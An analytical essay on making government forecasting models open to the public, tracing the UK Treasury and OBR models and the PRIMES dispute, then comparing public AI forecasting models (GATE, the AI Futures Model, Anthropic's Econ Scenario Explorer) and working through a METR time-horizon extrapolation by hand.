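The Treasury told Parliament who supplied the model, but not how many people used it. The best-known user is the ITEM (Independent Treasury Economic Model) Club, founded in 1977 and sponsored by the accountancy firm EY. According to EY's *Economics*, the club uses the Treasury's model to forecast growth, inflation and interest rates.

The club has often disagreed with the government's forecasts while using its model. In one case it expected exports to lead a recovery, while the Treasury expected the housing market and consumer spending to lead it, according to Investment Week's *Ernst refutes Treasury forecast recovery*. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that has made the official forecasts since 2010, wrote in *The macroeconomic model* (2013) that the club was using the 2008 version of the model and that its forecasts had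 regularly differed from official ones made with that version. The OBR explained that forecasters using the same model can reach very different results because their judgements differ.

The clearest result of access was a rival forecast. Comparing two forecasts from the same model shows how much depends on the forecasters rather than the equations. But it is a poor way to find faults in the equations, because both forecasters use the same ones.

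It took a separate institution to find those faults. By the mid-1970s public money paid most of the cost of four large models of the UK economy, according to the Bank of England's *Economic models and policy making*. They belonged to the Bank, the Treasury, the National Institute of Economic and Social Research and the London Business School. Schedule 5 gave the public access only to the Treasury's model. In September 1983 the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC), a public funder, set up the ESRC Macroeconomic Modelling Bureau at the University of Warwick to compare models and make them more open, according to the Bureau's website.

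Modellers deposited copies of their programs with the Bureau, whose staff ran the same experiments on each. Fisher, Tanna and colleagues (1989), in *Comparative Properties of Models of the UK Economy*, simulated six standard policy changes on five models, keeping conditions as consistent as they could. They traced the differences in the results to how the models treated exchange rates, imports, consumption and price adjustment. Readers could not have learned this by comparing five competing forecasts, because the forecasts would also have differed in their inputs and judgements. The Bureau closed on 30 September 1999.

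Outsiders also checked the Treasury's record. *An historical perspective on the forecasting performance of the Treasury Model* examined forecasts of growth in consumer spending from 1967 to 1989. It found no bias over the whole period, but the forecasts switched from too high to too low around 1977. Rerunning the old forecasts with correct inputs, as envisaged in Schedule 5, would help to show whether the equations or the assumptions had changed.

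Ministers came to regret some of the published numbers. By the 1980s the Treasury was also publishing estimates of how much room the Chancellor, the UK's finance minister, had for tax cuts. Lawson, by then Chancellor, told a parliamentary committee that foolish talk about this figure had contributed to a fall in the pound, and that he wanted to stop publishing it. The committee replied that any loose talk had come from the Treasury, and that Parliament could work out the figure for itself. Bruce-Gardyne thought commentators' calculations were still different from guesses published under the Treasury's name. If he was right, a government's own headline number causes more trouble than outsiders' runs of its model.

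### Today's terms at the OBR

Section 10 of the *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* repealed Schedule 5. According to the official commentary on the Act, the OBR's new duty to produce forecasts supersedes the Treasury's old duties, which included providing access to the model. The new duty doesn't require anyone to let the public run the model, so the public lost that right when forecasting moved to the OBR.

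In practice, access is now easier. The OBR posts the model's code and a list of its variables on its website, most recently in October 2025, and anyone can download them. Under its main terms, users run the code on their own assumptions and must not regard the results as forecasts by the OBR or the Treasury. The OBR provides the code "as is", with no promise that it is free of errors, and accepts no liability for any loss.

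Using the code costs money, however, because it runs in EViews, a commercial statistics program. In 2013 it ran in Winsolve. The documentation is also out of date. The 2013 paper prints every equation with its evidence. For example, it reports that the OBR's household spending equation uses data from 1972 to 2002, and that a 1% rise in real labour income raises spending by 0.12% in the first quarter and 0.96% in the long run. An economist who doubts those numbers can estimate them again. But the OBR has since revised several equations and says only that it will describe the changes in due course. HM Treasury's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement between the two bodies that isn't legally binding, promises updated documentation "as time and resources allow".

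Most of the official forecast also comes from outside the code. The OBR calls its model a computational tool, and its committee decides the main features of each forecast. The model takes future oil prices and interest rates from financial markets, tax receipts from the tax authority's separate models, and the economy's potential output from several other methods. The code needs an equation for each of these, so the 2013 version keeps each at its last recorded value. When the OBR makes a forecast, it overrides those equations with its own figures.

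Anyone who ran that code without changing these lines would get a forecast that nobody believes. If the toy model's owner did the same with algorithmic efficiency, the public version would hold efficiency at 1 and give a time horizon of 384 hours after two years instead of 3,456. The code would be genuine and complete, but the answer would be too low by a factor of nine. Users still have to find the forward data, as they did in 1978, though the OBR now explains how it makes its own.

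### The PRIMES dispute

The European Commission relies on PRIMES, a forecasting model it doesn't own. The model projects energy demand, supply, prices and emissions for European countries, in five-year steps as far as 2070. A company spun off from a university laboratory in Athens develops it, according to the Commission's *PRIMES*. The Commission's inventory of its models, *Annex 4 analytical methods*, lists PRIMES as third-party property and not open source. The Commission has used it to assess major laws, including a 2021 proposal on binding national cuts in greenhouse gas emissions (European Commission, *Impact Assessment Report*, 2021).

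Critics have complained for years that PRIMES lacks transparency. Energy Transition's *Devil in the detail of Europe’s 2050 transport model* (2018) called it "a black box veiled in secrecy". Szabó's *Biofuel Policy-Making Based on Outdated Modelling* (2023) described it as a private model with limited transparency and reported faults in its method for estimating the cost of cleaner road transport.

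"Secrecy" overstates the case somewhat. Ricardo's *The PRIMES Model* (2018) is a public description of well over a hundred pages. The Commission also lets interested groups comment on inputs before it makes its main projection, the EU Reference Scenario. CAN Europe (2025), a network of climate campaigners, used the 2025 round to point out that the data came with no explicit reason for the range of technologies covered. It still asked for open data and open source.

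The documents don't let outsiders test how a disputed input affects the model's results. In *EU’s climate calculator needs an overhaul*, an opinion piece on the site e-mc2.gr, politicians repeated a think tank's finding that PRIMES greatly overestimates the cost of electric boilers. They wrote that this "likely" ruled out such boilers for industry in the model's results. Without a copy of PRIMES, they couldn't enter a lower cost to check. The European Commission says that the model can be used for sensitivity analysis, but outsiders depend on the people who hold the model to run it.

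Replacing a private model is also slow. In 2018 openmod, a network promoting open energy modelling, observed that the Commission was moving from closed models such as PRIMES to transparent ones of its own. Yet the emissions proposal three years later relied on PRIMES, and CAN Europe was still commenting on the model's buildings module in 2025.

### Terms for an AI forecasting duty

A law that opened AI forecasting models to the public would have to specify whom it binds. Schedule 5 named the Treasury, so the right of access ended when another body took over the forecasts. A rule that bound only a model's owner would not cover a government that relies on a private model, as the Commission does. It would be safer to require that the public can run any AI model whose projections a government cites to justify a decision. The government would then have to obtain publication rights before it commissioned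 the work. Schedule 5 also required the Treasury to keep a model. Without such a requirement, officials could avoid giving access by relying on experts' guesses instead.

The law would also have to define a complete release. Code alone is not enough, as the frozen variables in the OBR's 2013 code show. Users need a full set of future inputs that they can run on the first day and then change, with a labelled public estimate in place of any confidential figure. They also need the dated version that produced the official forecast, in a form that runs on free software. The release should also list each judgement, with its size and a reason. AI forecasters can do this in a few sentences, as Lifland did when he moved his coding date from late 2030 to mid 2032.

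Choosing the outputs for an AI duty would be harder than it was in 1975. Unemployment and retail prices had established official statistics, and the Treasury could add other variables as it saw fit. AI capability has no official measure, and a test can become useless within a year or two as systems master it. The duty should therefore name quantities that an independent organisation will measure, such as time horizons, and let a public body replace them when they stop being useful.

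Error analysis would be the most valuable term to copy but also the hardest to meet, because it requires the true values of past inputs. The Treasury could look up past oil prices, but a government that had assumed threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency could not look up the true rate, because developers keep much of the evidence private. The 1975 bill offers one possible compromise. An amendment moved by the industry minister, Eric Varley, let ministers ask companies how much they spent on research, while another barred them from demanding details of know-how. Similarly, a developer might report how much compute it had used, or how much less it needed to match last year's result, without describing its methods.

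The OBR's disclaimer would need little change for AI forecasting models. Funding for people to use the models is easier to overlook. Schedule 5 gave the public access to the Treasury model but no money to use it, and systematic comparison of models began only eight years later, when a research council funded the Bureau. The Economics Observatory's *Macroeconomic Modelling Review* now recommends that UK modellers run a standard forecast, perhaps every year, on the same data and over the same periods, because open code alone doesn't make models comparable. For AI forecasting models, that could mean giving each one the same path of compute and comparing the resulting time horizons.

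The law would also need deadlines. Schedule 5 gave the Treasury a year to begin publishing forecasts, but it set no date for opening the model and required an analysis of errors only "from time to time". Analysis of an economic forecast's errors can wait a few years, but AI forecasts go out of date much faster. A yearly analysis, published before the next official projection, would let officials correct the model while they were still using it.

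## Choosing what users can change: public AI models compared

The Treasury's outside users got a whole program but had to find its future inputs themselves. Publishers of AI models usually put the model on a web page with every input filled in, so visitors only have to change the ones they disagree with. The publisher has to decide which inputs to offer. Anthropic asks visitors to its economic model five questions, while the AI Futures Model has 33 parameters and Epoch AI's GATE has a dozen for general economics alone. The values that the publisher fixes can affect the result as much as the ones visitors can change.

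### The Full Takeoff Model and GATE

The Full Takeoff Model of 2023 was the forerunner of today's public models. Tom Davidson of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, designed it for a report on how fast AI might transform the economy. Epoch AI wrote the code, ran the simulations and built a website where readers could enter their own parameters, as it explains in *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

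Users of Davidson's model set how much effective compute it would take to train an AI that can do every task, and how much less would be enough for an AI that can do 20% of them. In the model, AI gradually automates AI research, which speeds up software progress. Davidson's settings gave 2040 for AI that could do every task. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than those settings assumed, and users who enter newer figures get a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s, which they could not have worked out from the published date alone.

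GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, keeps the compute requirement and the gap below it but places them in a model of the world economy, where extra output pays for more compute. AI automates nothing new until training compute reaches a threshold. After that, each tenfold increase automates an equal share of the remaining tasks. If full automation needs a million times as much compute as the threshold, each tenfold increase automates a sixth of those tasks. If effective compute grew twelvefold a year, as in the toy model, the transition would take about five and a half years. With a thousandfold gap, it would take less than three.

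GATE's users can't set investment directly, because an imaginary planner decides how much the whole world saves and invests to maximise a typical household's lifetime welfare. In the basic version, the planner knows exactly how automation will unfold and spends early to hasten it. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the article that launched the model, reports that investment in compute may exceed 10% of world GDP, about 50 times its level at the time. In the model, growth during automation is 2 to 20 times the recent average of about 3% a year, or 6% to 60%. With the default settings, the planner immediately devotes 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, to AI.

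Epoch AI calls that last result unrealistic, and it doesn't present any of these numbers as its own forecasts. It says GATE could underestimate growth because the model leaves out progress in technologies other than AI, or overestimate growth because the model lets software replace people at every task, although many jobs would need robots.

Users can switch on add-ons that change how the planner behaves. The technical paper, *GATE* (2025), describes two. Epoch AI's online documentation lists three because it includes the choice of whether displaced workers move smoothly to the remaining tasks or leave work permanently. There is no intermediate option.

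One add-on covers research that benefits people who didn't pay for it. Companies do too little of this research, so the user enters a number for how much they undervalue it. If the number is 2, the planner invests as though only half of its research spending counted. It plans once on that mistaken assumption and never revises the plan, even when the research turns out better than expected.

The other add-on models investors' doubts about how far automation will go. The user supplies several possible curves relating compute to automation. The curves start out the same, but all except one level off before full automation. As compute grows, the planner rules out curves that automation has already exceeded. Epoch AI built the model so that the curve reaching full automation is always the true one. A user can therefore make investors doubt full automation but can't simulate a world in which it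 never happens. Someone who expects AI to stall at 60% of tasks can only approximate this by setting the compute requirement high enough to put full automation far in the future.

Epoch AI also limits the range of each input, and those limits can reflect strong opinions. One input sets how far plentiful work on some tasks can make up for scarce work on others. If AI supplied unlimited labour for a third of all tasks while labour on the rest stayed the same, combined output would rise by only 8% at the lowest allowed value, −5, by 87% at the default of −0.65, and more than sevenfold at the highest, −0.2. Users can't go higher because Epoch AI requires tasks to complement each other, so that the work AI can't do always holds back the rest. The playground also lets users vary the world's initial labour force between 3.4 and 3.8 billion, which has little bearing on anyone's view of AI.

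For policy questions, the *GATE* paper suggests simulating a cap on the size of training runs or a tax on hardware. The current version of the model gives no wages, prices or interest rates, so an official could see how a cap affects world output but not wages.

Epoch AI has published the model's equations, the reasons for its default values and an outline of how the program solves it. The paper directs readers to the playground, where they can save, compare and export runs, rather than to the code. It doesn't explain how the program avoids getting stuck on a solution that is only locally the best, though a bracketed drafting note left in an appendix suggests adding an explanation. Outsiders need one because Epoch AI warns users that some odd results may be solver errors.

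### The AI Futures Model

GATE has one planner for the whole world. The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, follows a single leading AI company and projects how quickly AI takes over that company's research. It does not project GDP or jobs.

Its first stage ends with an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that the company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The model starts from METR's measurements of time horizons. The user chooses how fast the horizon doubles, whether doublings get easier, and how long a horizon an Automated Coder needs. The model converts that horizon into an amount of effective compute. It then estimates when the company will reach that amount, based on the growth of its computing power and staff and the help AI already gives its researchers. The project updated the model in 2026 with new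 evidence on AI revenue and how much AI speeds up programmers, and its dates became slightly earlier.

The second stage covers research taste, the project's term for skill at choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. Automated coders can write experiments almost instantly, but the company still has limited compute to run them, so choosing good ones matters more. Users set how good AI's taste is when the Automated Coder arrives and how quickly that taste improves. The stage ends when AI matches the best human researcher and the company no longer needs people for research.

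In the third stage, AI improves itself. The outcome depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. Suppose the first doubling of research speed takes six months. With Eli Lifland's central settings, and counting only improvements in taste, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. The next two take 7.2 and 8.6 months, and progress slows unless compute keeps growing. But in 38% of his simulations, the doublings get shorter. If each takes 70% as long as the last, the next two take 4.2 and 2.9 months, and an endless series of doublings would take 20 months in total. The series does end, because the project assumes that intelligence has limits. The same equations can therefore produce superintelligence within months or an intelligence explosion that dies down.

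Changing the shape of the time-horizon trend can move the result by years. With Daniel Kokotajlo's settings, in which doublings get easier, full automation of coding arrives in 2029. If doublings stay equally hard, it arrives in 2034. If they also take about four months each, as in recent data, it arrives in 2030. But Kokotajlo wasn't sure that he should change the trend alone. Someone who rejects the accelerating trend probably also interprets long time horizons differently, and so has a different view of how long a horizon automated coding requires. Visitors who move one slider and leave the other 32 unchanged can easily end up with a combination of settings that nobody believes.

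Most of what the model omits is outside the company, including AI's effect on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. The model also assumes that progress in training data keeps pace with progress in algorithms. According to the project, data support only some of the parameter values, and the rest are intuitive guesses.

Members of the AI Futures Project adjust the model's output rather than treating it as the project's forecast. Lifland did this, and Kokotajlo moved his date from 2029 to 2030. The project's home page shows the members' own probabilities for the full automation of software engineering and links separately to the interactive model. This seems the best practice among the public models, because visitors can see both the model's output and the forecasters' own views.

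Many visitors will never change the default settings and will read the opening screen as the project's view. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of a January 2026 post, the site switched its default from Lifland's parameters to Kokotajlo's to reduce public confusion. Anyone who cites a result from the site should therefore record the date and whose settings produced it.

### Anthropic's Econ Scenario Explorer

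The explorer is the clearest case so far of an AI developer releasing a forecasting model. Anthropic published version 1.0 in September 2026 as a web page, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set out the model behind it, which projects the US economy to the start of 2030. Visitors answer five questions about the next few years:

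- Which tasks will AI be able to do?
- How much will people use it for those tasks?
- How much of the work will it do by itself?
- How much more productive will it make people?
- How long will displaced workers take to find a new job?

The model treats the economy as a huge collection of tasks. AI can affect only knowledge work, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of US workers. The main calculation needs three of the answers. In the lines below, *reach* is the share of all paid work that AI can do or help with, *use* is the share of that work that people actually do with AI, and *saving* is the fall in the cost of each task, measured in logarithms:

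```
work done with AI    =  reach × use
productivity gain    ≈  0.6 × reach × use × saving
```

The 0.6 is labour's share of national income. In the middle scenario, reach is 0.30, use is 0.40 and saving is 0.45. That saving means AI makes people about 57% more productive at the tasks where it is used. AI is then used in 12% of all work, and economy-wide productivity rises by about 3%.

GDP rises by much more than that, 8.3%, because automated work needs machines. In this scenario the country has 13.8% more capital than it would have without AI. Capital earns 40% of income, so the extra capital adds about 5.5% to output, and higher unemployment slightly reduces it. The answer to the third question matters here because workers still earn the wage for a task when AI only helps with it, but the whole wage goes to the owners of the machines when AI does the task alone, however small the saving.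 The displaced knowledge workers then look for jobs elsewhere, and the answer to the fifth question determines how hard it is for them to change occupation.

Korinek and colleagues chose three sets of answers as scenarios:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work AI can do or help with | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
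| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Yearly GDP growth by 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Knowledge workers' wages, compared with no AI | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wages, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
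| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the extreme scenario, the country is a third richer than it would have been without AI, but total labour income is almost the same, since a 45% share of an economy 1.32 times as large is about 60% of the economy without AI. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would restore knowledge workers' income, but doubt that it would happen unprompted.

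The paper states that its scenarios are not predictions, attaches no probabilities to them, and notes that its views are not necessarily Anthropic's. "We have agency over which future is likely to materialize," the Anthropic economist Peter McCrory said, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*. Leaving out probabilities is reasonable for planning, but visitors don't learn which scenario Anthropic itself expects. Someone who shares the forecast that Anthropic gave the White House in 2025 would presumably put less weight on the modest scenario. The explorer would be more informative if Anthropic gave its own answers to the five questions.

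### What the survey shows

Anthropic put the same five questions to the public through the polling firm Morning Consult, which surveyed 10,980 US adults from 11 to 23 August 2026. Respondents judged when AI would match a skilled professional at eight tasks, from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. 24% thought AI could already build and maintain a software product, and 52% expected it to run a small online business without employees by 2030. On the hardest task, a Nobel-level discovery, 39% expected AI to make one by 2030, while 40% said it never would.

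Korinek and colleagues turned each person's answers into inputs and ran the model on them. The median result was GDP 8.6% higher than without AI and unemployment of 4.6%, close to the substantial scenario. GDP gains for the middle half of respondents ranged from 3% to 19%. Anthropic reports that about one in ten respondents had views in line with the extreme scenario. Respondents answered questions about AI and did not forecast GDP themselves. The model used fixed assumptions to turn their answers into economic results.

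The finding that the public expects something like the substantial scenario also depends heavily on which survey question the researchers used. They counted how many of the eight tasks a person expected AI to manage and treated the count as a share of knowledge work. Six tasks out of eight became 71%, which is 44% of all paid work. But when the survey asked people in knowledge jobs how much of their own working time would go to tasks AI could do as well as they could, the median answer was 27%. That would be 17% of all paid work, less than in the modest scenario. With the other answers at their medians, the paper's approximate equations give a GDP gain of around 4%. Korinek and colleagues report the difference and observe that such gaps are common in surveys about new technology.

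The web page gives the typical respondent's GDP gain as 10%, while the paper gives 8.6%. The paper's figure is the median of 3,259 runs, one for each person who answered all five questions. Running the model once on the median answers gives 10% or 11% with the approximate equations, which probably explains the page's figure. Both methods are defensible, but if a journalist quotes both figures, the difference will look like a change in public opinion.

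### What the explorer fixes or leaves out

The five questions don't cover the supply of capital, but over half of the GDP gain in the substantial scenario comes from extra capital. Korinek and colleagues assume that capital grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it. This is half of another study's long-run estimate, but they explain that it is still more than five years of saving at historical rates would suggest. They chose the higher figure because investors around the world finance computing equipment and companies can build it in a year or two.

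In the paper's own tests, lowering this number from 3 to 1 would reduce the GDP gain in the extreme scenario from 32.4% to 21.3%. If capital were available without limit at the present price, GDP would rise by 43.3%. Average wages vary even more, from 9.2% lower than without AI to 30.1% higher. On the web page, Anthropic presents rising average wages across the three scenarios as one of its main findings, but with a value of 1, average wages would fall in the substantial and extreme scenarios.

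Another fixed value sets how slowly knowledge workers' pay adjusts when demand for them drops. Korinek and colleagues find no agreed estimate in the literature and assume that half the gap closes each year. In the extreme scenario, fully flexible pay would fall by 42% and leave only 2.6% of knowledge workers unemployed. Very rigid pay would end up 2.8% higher than without AI, with 24% of them unemployed. Changing this value can affect knowledge workers' unemployment more than switching from the modest to the extreme scenario. Korinek and colleagues write that users of the explorer can set values "freely", but it is unclear whether they mean only the five answers or also fixed values like this one.

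Visitors can't make knowledge work expand by changing their answers, because the model fixes how strongly demand responds to cost at 0.5. Suppose AI lets lawyers review contracts in half the time and at half the cost. Clients would then order about 41% more reviews, but with each taking half as long, lawyers would work 29% fewer hours. If the value were 1.5, clients would order 2.8 times as many reviews and lawyers' hours would rise by 41%. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that published estimates of this value range from below 1 to above 1. Some of their reviewers questioned whether the occupations exposed to AI would shrink at all, a doubt visitors can't test in the model.

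The explorer also lets AI speed up research only slightly. In the model, research receives a slowly rising share of GDP, so a richer economy spends more on it. In the extreme scenario, this raises the growth of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02% a year, and by 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of this effect a likely lower bound because the model leaves out some of the ways research and automation reinforce each other. More than one reviewer also criticized this omission.

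The equations don't include AI systems that improve themselves recursively, even though Anthropic says the extreme scenario probably requires them. Korinek and colleagues explain that the figures for how productive AI becomes already include any gains from this process. Visitors who expect an intelligence explosion therefore have to work out its consequences elsewhere, perhaps with the AI Futures Model, and enter them as answers to the questions on capability and productivity.

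The model also leaves out advances in robotics, business cycles, financial crises, policy responses and catastrophic risks. Nor does it include the chance that unemployed people spend less and so cause further layoffs. Axios adds political obstacles to this list, such as opposition to data centres and demands to pause AI development. The model's starting assumption that labour receives 60% of income before AI is conventional but debatable. Axios reports that workers' share had fallen to a record low of 53% in the second quarter of 2026, though different ways of measuring the share may account for much of the difference.

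Anthropic deserves credit for publishing criticism that it hasn't resolved. Eighteen economists, including Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, commented on a draft of the paper. In response, the team let returns to capital rise and let wages in exposed and unexposed jobs diverge. Anthropic lists other objections as still open. Reviewers complained that the model doesn't follow individual workers and so gives only a coarse picture of what they lose when displaced. Several wanted a clearer statement that it excludes the extra demand from building data centres. Some thought the extreme scenario was a thought experiment, and others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

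Anthropic doesn't appear to have released the explorer's code or the individual survey answers, since neither the web page nor the paper mentions a release. But the paper gives all 44 equations that the program solves for each month, the order in which to solve them, and the value and source of every parameter. A competent economist could use it to rebuild the model and change the assumptions about capital, pay or demand.

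The survey is harder to reproduce. Korinek and colleagues publish the questions, the rules for converting answers into inputs, and the median and quartiles for each input. Outsiders can't recover the 3,259 runs from those figures because they don't know which answers came from the same person. For example, if people who expect very capable AI also expect heavy use of it, the results vary much more than if the answers were unrelated. Publishing each person's anonymized answers would solve this. The model's starting values also draw partly on Anthropic's records of how people use Claude, its AI model, and outsiders can see only the summaries the company publishes.

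### Few inputs or many

| | GATE | AI Futures Model | Econ Scenario Explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change | Compute needed for automation, returns to research, links between tasks, investment costs | Trend in time horizons, growth of compute, quality of AI's research taste | Five answers about AI's abilities, use and effects on workers |
| Publisher fixes | AI can eventually do every task; tasks always complement each other | AI doesn't speed up chip design or production | Supply of capital, speed of pay adjustment, response of demand, small effect on research |
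| Publisher has released | Playground, equations, default values with reasons | Interactive website with a full explanation | Web page, equations, all parameter values |
| What the output means | Conditional forecasts, not Epoch AI's own | A starting point that the forecasters adjust | Scenarios without probabilities |

The explorer is by far the easiest of these to use. Ordinary people can answer its questions, although many gave up or weren't sure. Morning Consult asked roughly half the sample about 2030 and the rest about 2027, so the 3,259 people who answered every question were about three in five of those eligible. Polling the public on how quickly AI's research taste improves would not be useful. Because Anthropic chose the remaining values itself, visitors are also less likely to choose combinations that make no sense.

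Visitors' answers decide where they land within a range that Anthropic has largely chosen. Two people who disagree completely about AI will both find that knowledge work doesn't grow and that research hardly speeds up. They may mistake this agreement for evidence, but it comes from the model's equations. GATE's users face the same problem with full automation, which happens eventually whatever they choose. Adding more sliders helps only if they control the assumptions that produce these fixed results.

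Users can more easily see what drives the results of a small model, such as the one Kwa built for METR. That model leaves out the full automation of coding and superhuman research taste, the developments behind the AI Futures Model's fastest runs, yet in most simulations it still projects research output 300 to 3,000 times higher by 2035. Kwa infers that AI could become extremely powerful without those developments. A user of the AI Futures Model could have turned down some of its settings to look for the same result, but would have had trouble telling whether the remaining equations were producing it.

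Publishers could keep the short list of questions and still show visitors how much the fixed values affect the results. The inputs most worth adding are those with a wide range of defensible values and a large effect on the result. For the explorer, these are the supply of capital, the speed at which pay adjusts and the response of demand to lower costs. Anthropic could put them on an optional second screen and release the code for economists who want to change the equations. For everyone else, it could print the effect of the fixed values beside each answer, since Korinek and colleagues have already calculated much of it. The extreme scenario's headline would then read "GDP up 32%, or between 21% and 43% depending on the supply of capital".

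## Running a forecast on your own assumptions: a worked example

A reader can make a simple forecast with a calculator instead of a public model's sliders. For example, a reader may want to know when the time horizon of AI systems will reach a work year, or 2,000 hours (50 weeks of 40 hours). In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported a horizon of 27 hours and a doubling time of 3.6 months. Growing from 27 to 2,000 hours takes about 6.2 doublings, the base-2 logarithm of 2,000 ÷ 27. At 3.6 months each, they take about 22 months, so the horizon would reach a work year in autumn 2028.

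That is a single run of a model with one equation:

```
months = doubling time × log2(target / starting horizon)
```

To find out how far the answer can be trusted, the user should go through six steps in order:

1. Reproduce a result that the publisher has printed.
2. List the assumptions, including the structural ones.
3. Change the inputs one at a time.
4. Change them together.
5. Change the structure of the equation.
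6. Report the result as a scenario, with its inputs and its range.

### Reproducing the result and listing the assumptions

Reproducing a published number shows whether the user has understood it. METR introduced the time horizon measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR calculates it. Skilled people attempt each task so that METR can estimate how long it takes them, and AI systems then attempt the same tasks several times. METR fits a curve relating success to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR publishes its analysis code and the raw data for its earlier sets of tasks, so outsiders can rerun the whole calculation. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* reran it with a different statistical method and got a doubling time of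 4.3 months, close to METR's figure at the time.

A reader who can't run code can compare two measurements. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, the best model METR had measured by January 2026. Going from 5 hours to 27 takes 2.4 doublings. Over the year or so since that model came out, that is about five months per doubling, slower than METR's 3.6 months. METR could still be right, because it fits its trend through many models and moved to harder tasks during 2026, but the difference is a good reason to try other doubling times.

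The 22-month answer assumes that 27 hours is the right starting point, 3.6 months the right doubling time, and a work year at 50% success the right target. It also assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of time and that a task's length remains a good guide to its difficulty far beyond the tasks METR has tested.

### Changing one input at a time

METR treats its estimates of human working time as exact, although some tasks have few successful human attempts and others have none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong blogger ErnestScribbler, found that a systematic error in those times as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. That puts the starting point between 12 and 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

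METR's publications give two alternatives to the 3.6-month doubling time. The older trend is seven months. METR (2026), which announced an enlarged set of tasks in January, gives 131 days, or 4.3 months, for models released since 2023.

| Change to the calculation | Months to target |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| Start at 12 hours | 27 |
| Start at 62 hours | 18 |
| Doubling time of 4.3 months | 27 |
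| Doubling time of 7 months | 43 |
| Target of one work month (167 hours) | 9 |
| Target of ten work years | 34 |
| 80% success instead of 50% | 33 |
| 90% success | 39 |

An error in the starting horizon adds or removes a fixed number of doublings, while an error in the doubling time multiplies the whole time needed to reach the target. Halving the starting horizon or doubling the target would delay the date by just 3.6 months. Whether a model's horizon is 20 or 27 hours therefore matters much less than the pace of doubling.

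Changing the success rate takes one more formula. METR (2026), in a note on its modelling assumptions, gives the horizon at any success rate *p*:

```
horizon at p = 50% horizon × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)
```

β is the steepness of the curve. When β is low, success falls off slowly as tasks get longer, so the 80% horizon is far below the 50% one. At 80% success, the bracket equals a quarter, so the target is 2/β doublings further away. A researcher commenting on the reanalysis of METR's data gave METR's 80% horizon for Opus 4.5 as 42 minutes, about a seventh of its 50% horizon, which implies a β of about 0.7. If the latest models have a similar β, their 80% horizon is just under four hours, and a work year is 9.1 doublings away at 80% success, compared with 6.2 at 50%.

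The 80% figure is weaker evidence than the 50% one. METR (2026), in a note on the measure's limitations, warns that both come from the same two-parameter curve, so an AI that improves on long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. The curve is also very sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. When METR's analyst counted every Claude Opus 4.6 attempt at tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 80% horizon almost doubled, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the AI's record had only improved.

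People also disagree about what 80% success means. It could mean an 80% chance of completing a task of average difficulty for its length, or a randomly chosen task of that length. A few very hard tasks lower the average success rate on random tasks, so for one model the reanalysis got a task length of about 110 minutes under the first definition and 5 minutes under the second. At the current pace, that gap equals about 16 months of progress.

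### Changing inputs together

Changing one input at a time doesn't show the effect of two being wrong in the same direction. Three starting points (12, 27 and 62 hours) and three doubling times (3.6, 4.3 and 7 months) make nine combinations, few enough to work out by hand. The answers range from 18 to 52 months, with a median of 27. The original answer of 22 months is the third shortest of the nine because it uses the shortest doubling time METR has published.

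With more inputs, a computer can draw the values at random:

```
repeat 10,000 times:
    start         = random value between 12 and 62 hours
    doubling time = random value between 3.6 and 7 months
    months        = doubling time × log2(2000 / start)
sort the results and read off the median and the extremes
```

Kwa's small model for METR is a published example. Kwa drew its uncertain inputs from a distribution that makes middle values more likely, then varied each one while drawing the others at random. Two inputs had most of the effect on the forecast date for 99% automation of AI research: how quickly better software gets harder to find, and how much extra capability it takes to automate more of the work. The date generally fell after 2036 only when both were set to pessimistic values, which a user changing one slider at a time would have missed.

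Random draws can combine inputs that contradict each other, such as much slower compute growth and an unchanged doubling time of 3.6 months. When two inputs depend on each other, the program should draw one and calculate the other from it. Inputs from different sources can also conflict. A starting horizon for one set of tasks shouldn't be paired with a growth rate measured on another, nor an 80% starting point with a 50% target.

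### Changing the structure: doublings that get shorter

The equation so far assumes exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. Now suppose each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The first takes 3.6 months, the second 3.24 and the third about 2.9. Adding up *n* such doublings gives a new equation:

```
months = 3.6 × (1 − 0.9^n) / (1 − 0.9) = 36 × (1 − 0.9^n)
```

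With *n* at 6.2, the horizon reaches a work year after about 17 months instead of 22. As *n* grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total never exceeds 36 months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into three years, and the horizon becomes infinite in November 2029.

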